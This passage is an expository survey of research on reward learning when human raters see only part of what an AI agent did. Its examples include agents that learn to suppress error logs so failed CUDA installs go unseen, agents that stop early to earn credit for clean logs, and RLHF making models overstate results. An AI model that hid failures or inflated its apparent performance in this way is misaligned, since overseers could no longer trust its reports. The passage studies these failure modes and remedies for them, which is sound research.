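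The problem disappears, and J_obs equals J, if the rater knows exactly which policy they are rating, understands how the world works and reasons perfectly. Such a rater could even give correct ratings without seeing anything the policy did, by calculating its average return. Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, points out that in practice raters give their judgements before training has finished, so their beliefs may not fit the system that training produces.

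### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistake about a history with two numbers:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

For any history, at least one of the two errors is zero. Averaging each error over the histories a policy produces gives the policy's two errors. Lang and colleagues then compare the policy that standard training prefers with an optimal policy, one with the highest possible J.

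The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the optimal policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the optimal policy and a lower true return. Emmons gave Filan the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. If he sweeps the dirt under the sofa, that is deceptive inflation. If he keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, that is overjustification, because the cleaning takes longer and he disturbs his parents while they are trying to watch television.

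The main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, that training has settled on a policy that isn't optimal, and that the optimal policy isn't among those that look best to raters. Under these assumptions, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's histories gives:

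average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation combined with looking better, and overjustification is less underestimation combined with a lower true return.

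The comparison between the two policies follows mostly from the definitions. It doesn't depend on ratings or reinforcement learning, so it applies more widely than the paper's title suggests, to any process that selects what looks best to someone with incomplete information. Emmons said in the interview that he suspected it was this general, but he wanted to check the mathematics.

The word "deceptive" here does not imply intent. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the system, and that a system can learn by trial and error to mislead people. The definition also compares a policy with the optimal one, so a policy that misleads the rater does not count as deceptive if the optimal policy misleads them just as much. Lang and colleagues give examples in which an optimal action looks better than it is, and others in which a poor choice looks worse than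 it is.

Overjustification sounds less alarming, since the rater ends up better informed. Filan suggested that it is a burden people take on by being wary of deception. Emmons agreed that this was one way to see it and did not consider it a new danger. But the burden can be large, as the next example shows.

### The missing error message

An agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. The agent has three options:

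- It can stop, which adds nothing to the log.
- It can install CUDA with normal logging, which records either a success or an error.
- It can install CUDA with error messages switched off, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace.

The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further penalty r, because the rater dislikes concealment. When the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure, so they expect a return of 1 − suspicion × (5 + r).

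The table uses the payoffs from the paper's appendix with r set to 1. The last two columns show how good each option looks on average to a rater with the given suspicion.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
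| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of working, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors. But if the rater's suspicion is 50%, standard training teaches the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the agent's return by 1.5 on average. If the suspicion is 90%, standard training teaches the agent the right action.

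The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure has a return of −4, while a hidden one looks worth 1 − suspicion × (5 + r) to the rater. Hiding therefore looks better until suspicion reaches 5 / (5 + r), or about 83% here. If the rater minds concealment more, r is higher and less suspicion is enough to prevent it. With r at 20, for example, the threshold is 20%.

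When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop, but it won't learn to do so at any level of suspicion. Attempting the installation and hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one. At 50% suspicion, the agent makes the attempt and hides the likely failure. At 90%, it makes the same attempt without hiding errors, to avoid the suspicion that an uninformative log would arouse. This is overjustification, and it leaves the rater 3.5 worse off than if the agent had stopped.

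The rater's suspicion also affects its own accuracy. Suppose the installation has an even chance of working. A rater with 50% suspicion gets an agent that hides every failure, so a log that mentions only the driver always means a hidden failure. A rater with 90% suspicion gets an agent that never produces such a log, so the suspicion is never tested. Emmons described to Filan how a rater could in principle choose how they form beliefs in order to get better behaviour. That would work in this example, but not if the installation had a 10% chance of success.

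The paper's second example reverses the logging, so that the default log records only errors. An agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A success adds 5 and a failure subtracts 1. With the default log, the rater can't tell a success from the agent stopping after Python, because neither produces an error. The agent can also ask for a verbose log, which shows that the installation worked, but the rater finds this annoying and takes 1 off the value of a success.

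If the installation has an even chance of working, normal logging adds 2 on average, verbose logging adds 1.5 and stopping adds nothing. But the agent never learns normal logging, the best option, because stopping guarantees a clean log and so always looks better to the rater. A rater who is 90% sure that a clean log means success thinks stopping has added 4.5, so the agent learns to stop. A rater who is only 10% sure thinks it has added 0.5, so the agent learns to produce verbose logs. The switch from verbose logging to stopping comes at 30%.

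The definitions fit this example a little awkwardly. An agent that stops to get credit for work it never did is clearly inflating its performance. It also meets the definition of overjustification, although it has not justified anything and has only avoided the silent successes that the rater would have slightly undervalued.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training agents on a simulated rater's choices, with various penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned action changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it differed from the prediction in four cases.

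Another example concerns events outside the agent's control. Sometimes an episode begins badly by chance. The agent can then collect an extra reward, but only by taking a route that reveals the bad start. Standard training can teach it to give up the reward to hide its bad luck. With the values reversed, it gives up reward to reveal good luck.

### Signs of the same pattern in language models

For answers that are simply right or wrong, overestimation means accepting a wrong answer, and underestimation means rejecting a right one. If training makes raters approve more often without making more answers right, they must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did accept more wrong answers after training. But they were also short of time, so the result is an example of the general pattern and not a clean test of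 partial observation.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's claims before and after RLHF. When the truth was unfavourable, the share of explicitly positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the truth was unknown, it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The paper concludes that training amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown, which is correct in percentage points, but the share grew by a larger factor when the truth was unfavourable. In both cases, the model learned to make things sound better than it had grounds to claim, much as deceptive inflation would predict. However, these figures don't measure how far raters overestimated the model's answers.

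The effect of training on deception also depends on the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning reduced deception by up to 70% in cooperative conversations about nutrition and up to 24% in those about charity. The tuned models often deceived more in strategic conversations, such as a housing task and a bargaining game. This suggests that feedback training does not inevitably lead to deception and can favour honesty where it rewards factual correctness.

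Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, as it does with a log file. Their theory therefore leaves out a problem with language models, which can describe their own work. For example, a system that manages someone's savings could tell them that the savings are growing.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a well-meaning assistant can sometimes have reason to hide information. The assistant in the paper wants exactly what the person wants but does not know in advance what that is, and both may see only part of the world. An action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information.

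They find three reasons why such an assistant might interfere. It may have private information that it can signal through what it lets the person see. It may interfere to learn the person's preferences from a choice made with less information. Or the person may make more mistakes when fully informed.

The third reason follows from the Boltzmann formula. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2 or 8, with equal probability. With beta at 1, a person who knows the size of the advantage picks A 88% of the time when it is 2 and almost always when it is 8, so they choose wrongly about 6% of the time overall. A person who doesn't know the size expects an advantage of 5 and chooses wrongly only 0.7% of the time. If people behaved like this, withholding this information would help them choose. It seems at least as likely that the formula poorly describes how people use information.

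Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal arrangement in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if some of its actions would count as interference on their own. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs when the assistant withholds something. Raters in feedback training, however, rarely know the policy.

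### What feedback can reveal when the belief is known

So far the learner has relied on the false assumption that the rater sees everything. Lang and colleagues next give the learner an exact account of what the rater saw and believed, and ask whether unlimited feedback would then determine the return.

A matrix B represents the rater's belief about which history produced each record, with a row for each record and a column for each history. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives the expected return of every record, which is all we can learn from the rater's choices. Some changes to G leave every expected return the same, because they raise the return of one history and lower the return of another that looks identical to the rater. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B.

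Not every change is possible, however, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. The matrix Γ does this adding up, and the set of all returns it can produce is its image, im Γ. The theorem states that a return function fits the feedback exactly when it has the form:

G + (any element of ker B ∩ im Γ) + (any constant)

The ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of elements that belong to both ker B and im Γ. If this set contains only zero, feedback determines the return up to a constant. That is enough to find the best policy, because adding the same amount to every history's return does not change which policy is best. If the set contains anything else, no amount of feedback from this rater can resolve the ambiguity.

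In the CUDA example, a log that confirms a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, feedback determines only their average value, which is 10. Both are in fact worth 10, but the feedback would be the same if a success were worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with error messages off. A learner that infers 0 and 20 will train the agent to hide errors, even though its model of the rater's belief is correct.

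In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes. The rater cannot tell a silent success from stopping, but the learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs:

1. The agent may do nothing at all, or it may try to install NumPy without Python and fail. Both leave clear logs, and comparing them shows how much worse a failure is than doing nothing.
2. Another clear log shows Python installed and then a failed attempt at NumPy. Replacing the failure with doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and stopping.
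3. If the rater is 90% sure that the silent log means success and values it at 4.5 more than stopping, then success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

The last step resembles the earlier example of the confident answer, where the learner needed two raters with different beliefs. As Emmons explained the general idea to Filan, each record gives the learner feedback on a bundle of possible outcomes, in proportions set by the rater's belief. The learner can separate the outcomes if these proportions vary enough from one record to another, but not if two outcomes always appear in the same proportion.

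When observations are deterministic and two histories look alike, there are more histories than records, so ker B contains a nonzero vector. Any solution then has to come from how returns are built from state rewards. Timing can help, for example. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden states look identical, but the rater's belief about which of them occurred depends on how long the uncertainty lasts, and this is enough to separate their values.

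Noise can be easier to deal with than missing information. Suppose two states are worth −1 and 2, and a signal identifies the right one two times in three. A rater who starts with even odds expects a value of 0 after one signal and 1 after the other. Because the rater weights the states differently after each signal, the learner can recover the difference of 3 between their values. This works even if the learner doesn't know which signal the rater saw each time, provided it knows how often the signals are wrong.

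A correct belief model can also lead to worse results. Suppose two actions look identical and are equally good, and a third looks different and is better. Standard training correctly favours the third, because the rater's estimate for the first two happens to be right. A belief-aware learner can infer only the average value of the first two, and may wrongly rank one of them above the third. When several returns fit the feedback, the learner needs another rule for choosing among them, perhaps a cautious one. Lang and colleagues leave the choice of rule as an open problem.

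### Four toy experiments

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning in the two installation examples, with the penalty r set to 1. They gave the learner a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories. The learner fitted a reward to each state and then calculated the best policy. The standard version assumed that the rater saw everything, while the belief-aware version used the true matrix B. Within each setting, all ten runs gave the same result.

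| Setting | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA: 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 90% trust in a silent log | Stop | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |
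| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 10% trust in a silent log | Install, verbose log | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |

Belief-aware training found the optimal action in three of the four settings, and standard training found it in none. But both CUDA settings have the ambiguity described above, so the theory does not guarantee success in either. Lang and colleagues attribute the one CUDA success, in the second row, to luck. The theory therefore explains only the two NumPy successes.

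The experiments confirm that the algebra works when the learner has a perfect model of a simulated rater, but they do not show that anyone could build such a model of a real rater.

### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

No developer will ever know B exactly. Lang and colleagues therefore prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a sufficiently small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred return:

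size of error in G ≤ (size of error in B) × (size of G) × Q

Q depends on B. It grows when different records give the rater nearly the same mixture of beliefs, because the learner then has little information for inferring the values. The theorem also bounds how much return the system can lose by following the inferred values.

The confident answer from the first section shows why Q matters. The learner inferred advantages of 1.8 if the answer was true and −2.2 if it was false, using raters who were 90% and 50% sure of it. If the learner wrongly puts the first rater's belief at 85%, it infers about 2.1 and −2.5, which are close enough to the original values.

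Now suppose the two raters are 90% and 85% sure, and so expect advantages of 1.4 and 1.2. If the learner estimates the second rater's belief at 88%, an error of three points, it infers an advantage of 2.4 when the confident answer is true and −7.6 when it is false. If it estimates 92%, it infers 0.4 and +10.4, which makes the confident answer far more valuable when it is false. These cases don't contradict the theorem, which covers only errors that are small compared with the differences between raters' beliefs. But raters with similar training and information may well have similar beliefs.

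The guarantee can also be loose. For the example signal that is right two times in three, the general formula gives a Q of 981, but a simpler bound, which applies because that matrix is square, gives 18.

The theorem is consistent with *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which found that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The two results concern different errors in the human model. Where the inferred reward is badly wrong, the demonstrator's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in a finite data set. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited feedback and a rater who follows the Boltzmann formula perfectly, so the only error is in B. Their theorem does not cover a rater who chooses in some other way. Both papers also assume that a perfect model would identify the right answer, which is false in the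 CUDA example.

A roughly correct belief model is good enough if the ambiguity vanishes, the rater's beliefs vary substantially between records, and the choice formula is right. A developer could calculate whether the first two conditions hold, but only after writing down B.

Modelling raters' beliefs is probably the hardest part. Even the CUDA example needs a matrix with five records and eight histories, and a real agent's work could go in a practically unlimited number of ways. Beliefs also differ between raters. More fundamentally, people do not hold beliefs about the complete state of a computer, let alone everything an agent did on it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them, such as whether the software works.

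Another option is to show raters more. Emmons told Filan that developers could build tools for inspecting what an agent did, and weigh the cost of the tools and the raters' time against the value of better feedback. He also hoped that the theory would extend to raters who see everything but cannot work out what it means. For example, a chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect has information that the opponent lacks. The paper does not develop this idea, and its theorems cover only raters who cannot see everything the system did.

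## Using a language model to stand in for the rater's beliefs

A rater can read every line of a proof without noticing that it fails. The theorems in *When Your AIs Deceive You* do not cover such a rater, and they also require the rater's probability for every possible history. Lang and Forré (2025) address both problems in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe the rater's beliefs in terms of features of the system's behaviour, such as correctness and clarity, and suggest getting those beliefs from a language model that imitates the rater.

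"Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The paper is theoretical and reports no trained system. Lang and Forré call the language-model part a "preliminary proposal". As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the whole procedure.

### Learning values from misjudged answers

A feature is a property of the behaviour that matters to the rater, and its strength is a number for how much of that property the behaviour has. Lang and Forré distinguish the true strengths from the strengths the rater believes are present. Each feature also has a value per unit, which is the same for every behaviour:

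true value = sum over features of (value per unit × true strength)

value as the rater sees it = sum over features of (value per unit × believed strength)

The rater's choices depend on the second sum, but the system should learn from the first. Both sums contain the same values per unit, so a learner that knows the believed strengths can work out those values from the rater's choices and then apply them to the true strengths.

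A believed strength can be an average over possibilities. If correctness is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, a rater who is 90% sure that a proof is valid gives it a believed correctness of 0.9. The earlier theory of partial observation is a special case in which each feature is a state of the world and its strength is how often the system visits that state.

Suppose the rater values correctness at 4 per unit and clarity at 1. They can check answers to easy questions but not long proofs, which they tend to believe when the writing is clear. They always judge clarity accurately.

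| Answer | True correctness | Believed correctness | Clarity | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy question, right but terse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: easy question, wrong but clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: long proof, wrong but clear | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| D: long proof, right but terse | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

With beta at 1, the rater prefers C to D about 95% of the time, although D is really worth 3 more. A learner that knows the table's believed strengths, but not the values, can correct this as follows:

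1. The rater prefers A to D about 92% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 2.4. To the rater, the two answers differ only in correctness, by 0.6, so correctness must be worth 2.4 / 0.6 = 4 per unit.
2. The rater prefers A to B about 95% of the time, an advantage of 3. A has one more unit of correctness and B has one more unit of clarity, so clarity must be worth 4 − 3 = 1.
3. Applied to the true strengths, these values make C worth 1 and D worth 4.

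The learner now ranks the two proofs correctly, although the rater never did. The rater's mistake about D was even useful. If the rater had judged all four answers accurately, A and D would have looked equally good, and so would B and C. The learner could then have inferred only that correctness is worth 3 more than clarity, not the value of either.

A learner would need the believed strengths even if it had the true ones. If it used only the true strengths to explain the rater's choices, the right answer would win some comparisons and lose others by the same margin. A beats B by 3 but D loses to C by 3, and D beats B by 0.6 but A loses to C by 0.6. If each comparison appeared equally often, the learner would assign equal value to correctness and clarity. A more flexible reward model could learn to treat long proofs differently, but it would then reproduce the last column of the table and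 give C the highest score.

### When the values cannot be recovered

The example works because the rater's beliefs about correctness and clarity vary separately. Suppose instead that the rater judges the correctness of every answer by its clarity, inferring 0.9 units of correctness from each unit of clarity. Each unit of clarity is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 1 = 4.6 to the rater. We can learn the total of 4.6 from the feedback, but not how much comes from each feature.

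This feedback fits values of 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity, but also values of 0 and 4.6. A right but terse answer is better than a clear but wrong one by 3 under the first pair, and worse by 4.6 under the second. More feedback of the same kind cannot help the learner choose between the pairs. Feedback on a few easy questions would help, provided the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones on them without relying on clarity.

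A rater who thinks every answer is equally likely to be correct causes the same difficulty in a simpler way. Correctness then adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison and cancels out, so the learner cannot infer anything about the value of correctness.

Lang and Forré's examples include a program with a flaw that the rater misses. If raters never notice a certain kind of flaw, their choices carry no information about how much it matters. But if they notice it in short programs, the learner can infer how much it matters from their choices about those programs and use that estimate for long ones.

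This step relies heavily on the assumption that a feature has the same value everywhere. A bug in a throwaway script may hardly matter, while the same bug in payment software could be disastrous. A developer could treat them as two features, but then the raters would have to notice both kinds at least some of the time, and they might only ever notice the harmless one.

### Completeness and covering

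Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if unlimited feedback would settle every question about true value that matters for the behaviours in the model. In the earlier theory's terms, no harmful ambiguity remains. Several sets of feature values may fit the rater's choices, but they must all agree on how much better one behaviour is than another.

The four answers satisfy this condition. C actually has one unit more clarity than D and one unit less correctness. The rater perceives exactly that difference between B and A, and considers it a loss of 3. The learner can therefore use the rater's judgement of the easy pair to compare the two proofs.

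A complete model can leave the values of some features undetermined. Suppose clarity consists of short sentences and plain words, and every answer has as much of one as of the other. A developer can't tell from feedback how much each contributes to the value of clarity, but the split doesn't affect any answer's score. It would matter if training produced answers with short sentences and obscure words. The developer therefore needs a model that is complete for everything the system might learn to do, including behaviour no rater has seen yet.

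All this still assumes that the developer knows which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré weaken this assumption with a concept they call covering. A substitute belief model has its own features, each with a true and a believed strength. It covers the rater's real belief model if, for any values the rater might hold, there is a way to value the substitute's features that reproduces both the rater's view of each behaviour and the behaviour's true value.

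For example, the substitute might have no feature for correctness but have one for true premises and another for valid steps. If the rater's idea of correctness is the average of the two, valuing each at 2 is equivalent to valuing correctness at 4. The averaging must hold for the rater's beliefs as well as for the truth. If the rater's belief about correctness depended only on the premises, values of 2 and 2 would give the right true values but would not explain the rater's choices.

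If a substitute covers the rater's belief model and is complete, feedback is enough to find the true values. Because the substitute covers the rater's model, at least one set of feature values fits the rater's choices and gives every behaviour its true value. Any other set that fits the choices gives the same values, up to a constant, because the substitute is complete. The learner can therefore use any set that fits, even if its features are nothing like the rater's.

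Adding features helps meet one condition but makes the other harder to meet. The substitute becomes less likely to leave out something the rater cares about, but the learner must infer a value for each added feature that can affect a score. That requires raters whose beliefs vary in more ways, and without that variation the feedback may not determine the values.

### Two networks and one probe

Lang and Forré propose taking the substitute's features from inside a large language model. When the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in these activations, which means that a weighted sum of the numbers indicates how strongly the property is present. A probe is a small model, here a set of weights, that computes such a sum.

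The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives a capable language model a full account of what the system did. The model's activations serve as the true feature strengths.
2. The developer makes an adapted copy of the model, whose activations should represent what the rater would think happened. These serve as the believed strengths.
3. Raters compare behaviours in the usual way. The developer fits a linear reward probe to the copy's activations, choosing weights that predict the raters' choices through the Boltzmann formula.
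4. The developer moves the probe, with its weights unchanged, to the original model. It now scores each behaviour by what happened instead of by what the rater thought happened, and the developer trains the system on these scores.

In the example, the copy would represent proof C as probably correct, as the rater does. The probe would learn that correctness is worth 4 and clarity 1. If the probe were then moved to the original, which represents C as wrong, it would give C a score of 1.

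Lang and Forré describe ordinary feedback training in the same terms. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top. The same network learns from the rater's choices and scores new outputs. This would give the right values if the network represented each answer as the rater saw it while learning and as it really was while scoring, but one network can do both only if the rater sees the answers correctly.

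In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for instance, the reward models were not given the story during training or scoring. Under Lang and Forré's proposal, the learner would fit the probe to a copy of the language model that was not given the story, then score answers with a model that was.

For the transfer to work, a direction in the activations has to mean the same thing in both networks. The copy must also represent the rater's mistakes at their full size. Suppose it instead represents values halfway between the truth and the rater's beliefs, with a correctness of 0.45 for proof C and 0.7 for proof D. The rater's preference for A over D still corresponds to an advantage of 2.4, but the copy represents a difference in correctness of only 0.3. The learner therefore infers that correctness is worth 8 and clarity is worth 5.

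These values still rank the four answers correctly, but they make clarity far too important. A terse answer that is half right is really worth 2 and a clear answer that is entirely wrong is worth 1, but the learner would score them at 4 and 5. The developer could not detect this error from the raters' choices, because the values of 8 and 5 predict every comparison in the table exactly. To check the copy, the developer would need to gather separate evidence of what raters believed, for example by asking them which proofs they thought were valid.

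### Ways to make the copy

Lang and Forré's simplest suggestion is to prompt the same network to think like a typical rater. Because the weights stay the same, directions in the activations have a good chance of keeping their meaning. However, the network may represent the rater's belief alongside the truth, and the proposal works only if it represents the belief instead of the truth.

Suppose the copy's activations contain one number for a proof's actual correctness and another for the correctness the rater would perceive. These are 0 and 0.9 for proof C, and 1 and 0.4 for proof D. A probe that has to predict the rater's choices will give the second number a weight of 4 and ignore the first. If the original network also computes the second number, the transferred probe will score C at 4.6 and D at 1.6, as the rater would. If the second number stays at zero without the prompt, correctness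 does not affect the scores, and C still wins by 1 to 0 because it is clearer. The probe does not use what the original network represents about the truth in either case. The substitute fails to cover the rater's belief model because no single set of weights both predicts the rater's choices and gives the true values.

In simple stories, language models do seem to represent what a character believes separately from what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion parameters each. In these stories, a character typically misses a change that the reader knows about. Linear probes on the models' attention heads, the parts that move information between words, could read off the character's belief and the truth separately. This suggests that a model can represent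 someone's mistake, but the same separation would make a transferred probe fail.

The developer could also fine-tune the copy on raters' answers to questions such as "Is this proof valid?" until it made the same mistakes. Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to infer from people's social media posts how their beliefs are connected. They checked the results against human annotations and surveys, and found that the model recovered the structure of those beliefs effectively. But they assessed the model's outputs, not the activations that a reward probe would read.

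A fine-tuned copy could produce the raters' wrong answers while its activations still represented the right ones. It would only have to learn, in its last layers, to output "valid" when a proof was clear. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations, so that a direction that represents correctness in the original model represents something slightly different in the copy. Training the copy harder to imitate raters could make this second problem worse.

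A developer could instead use an earlier checkpoint, a version of the network saved before training was complete. It would be less capable and might miss the same errors as a person, but it might also miss different ones. For example, it could answer chemistry questions better than any rater and still make common-sense mistakes that no rater would make. Later training may also have changed what the network's activations represent.

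A weaker model also doesn't necessarily lose track of the truth. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even Pythia-70m, with 70 million parameters, could represent the facts of such stories from an all-knowing reader's perspective. Long proofs are much harder than these stories, and a checkpoint might well fail on them, but its failures would match the raters' only by luck.

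The last suggestion is to withhold from the copy any information the rater lacked. In the CUDA example, the original would read the full record of the installation, while the copy would read only the log. Of the four methods, this seems the most likely to preserve the meaning of the activations, because both networks have the same weights and neither has to role-play.

A capable model might still draw a different conclusion from the same log than the rater did. It might put the chance of a hidden failure at 90% because a line is missing, when the rater put it at 50%. The developer could add a prompt about how suspicious raters usually are, but that brings back the difficulties of prompting. Withholding information also doesn't help with a rater who has the whole proof but cannot follow it, unless the developer can work out which parts the rater didn't understand. Such raters were one of the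 main reasons for moving to features.

### Whether a network can represent other people's mistakes

Lang and Forré acknowledge conflicting evidence about internal representations. Later research has made it clearer that language models represent false beliefs in some form, though almost all of it concerns characters in short, artificial scenarios.

The survey of theory of mind reports that probes can find directions in a model's activations that represent a character's belief. When researchers shifted the activations along such a direction, the model's answers about false beliefs changed significantly, which suggests that the direction plays a part in how the model answers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar representations in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes video. In a simple grid world, linear probes on some of its attention heads could distinguish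 another agent's true beliefs from its false ones.

These representations are less dependable than the model's representation of the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that a model's representation of the facts stayed fairly stable when they varied the prompt. Its representations of other people's beliefs changed, even when the variations should have made no difference. The belief representations were more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models, which suggests that better models would make better stand-ins for raters. But the exact wording of a prompt telling a model to think like a rater might still affect the result.

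Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how a model gets from such a story to its answer. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used causal mediation, which measures how much a component contributes to an output by intervening on that component. Some attention heads in the middle layers track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The representation can be a belief or something else, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Other heads in later layers then retrieve the answer.

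A mechanism that tracks a mismatch needs information about both sides of it, which is another sign that a model does not simply adopt a person's mistake when it answers questions about them. Because the later heads retrieve the answer separately, fine-tuning could plausibly change which answer they retrieve without changing the rest, although Sahin and colleagues did not test this. They leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specifically for beliefs.

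In one well-known test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but models often still answered "chocolate". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. Explaining that people can see through a transparent bag removed many of them. A developer who prompts a copy might likewise do better by stating what the rater could see and check than by asking it to imagine a typical rater.

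A model's outputs can also be wrong about what a person believes. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person held a false belief. Newer models may do better. The study measured the models' answers, so the models could have represented the belief internally without reporting it.

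In most of these tests, the story includes the reason for the character's mistake, usually that they did not see something. This is like a rater having an incomplete log, so the findings are most relevant to cases where information is withheld from the rater. It is harder to model a rater who reads a whole proof and overlooks the error in line 40. The copy would have to predict that this step would seem convincing to this kind of person, and then represent the proof as valid wherever the original represents it as invalid. None of these studies shows that a model can do this.

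A developer could at least test for this by fitting a probe for correctness on the original model, using proofs whose validity is known, and then applying the probe to the copy. On proofs that fool raters, the probe should classify the proof as valid if the copy has adopted the mistake, and as invalid if the copy has only learned to give the raters' answer. The second result would rule out the copy before anyone trained a system on its scores. It would also point to the reverse danger, that a model trained to predict people's judgements outputs what a person would think instead of what is true.

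Finally, the proposal assumes that the original network represents everything the rater cares about. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It reanalyses earlier experiments in which people successfully oversaw AI models with simple methods, and finds that their success probably came partly from knowledge the models lacked. If a rater marks an answer down for a reason that neither network represents, the probe will attribute the low rating to something else. The paper predicts that people's advantage will shrink as models become more capable, but by then the copy will have to imitate a rater who understands much less than the original network does.

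## Raters' beliefs about consequences and about the system being trained

A rater can see and understand everything a system has done and still misjudge its actions, because their value often depends on what happens next. For example, a rater comparing two half-finished games of chess has to guess how each will end. That guess depends on how well the rater understands chess and on how well they expect the system to play the rest of the game.

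GeReL and the Lunar Lander study dealt with people who are wrong about what actions do. More recent work examines how a rater's expectations affect their comparisons, and whether a learner can remove that effect. Two research groups have also tested whether changing people's expectations changes their ratings.

### What a rater might be adding up

In games and robotics, raters usually compare short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return, and ignore everything after the clip.

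Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of what the partial return leaves out. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is the only harm either clip shows, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

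Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return instead, which adds the rater's own estimate of what is still to come. When chance plays no part, the three scores are:

partial return = sum of the rewards in the clip

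regret = best possible return from the clip's start − (partial return + best possible return from its end)

bootstrapped return = partial return + return the rater expects from the clip's end

A simplified version of Marklund and Van Roy's example shows the difference. A robot stands in the second cell from the left in a row of seven, with a wall at the left end and a treasure in the rightmost cell, five steps away. Each step has a reward of −1 and the treasure has a reward of 10. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One rater knows about the wall. Another thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, as in some video games, and so believes that clip A ends with the robot one step from the treasure.

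| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Rater's choice, with beta at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A, 73% |
| Regret, rater knows about the wall | 2 | 0 | B, 88% |
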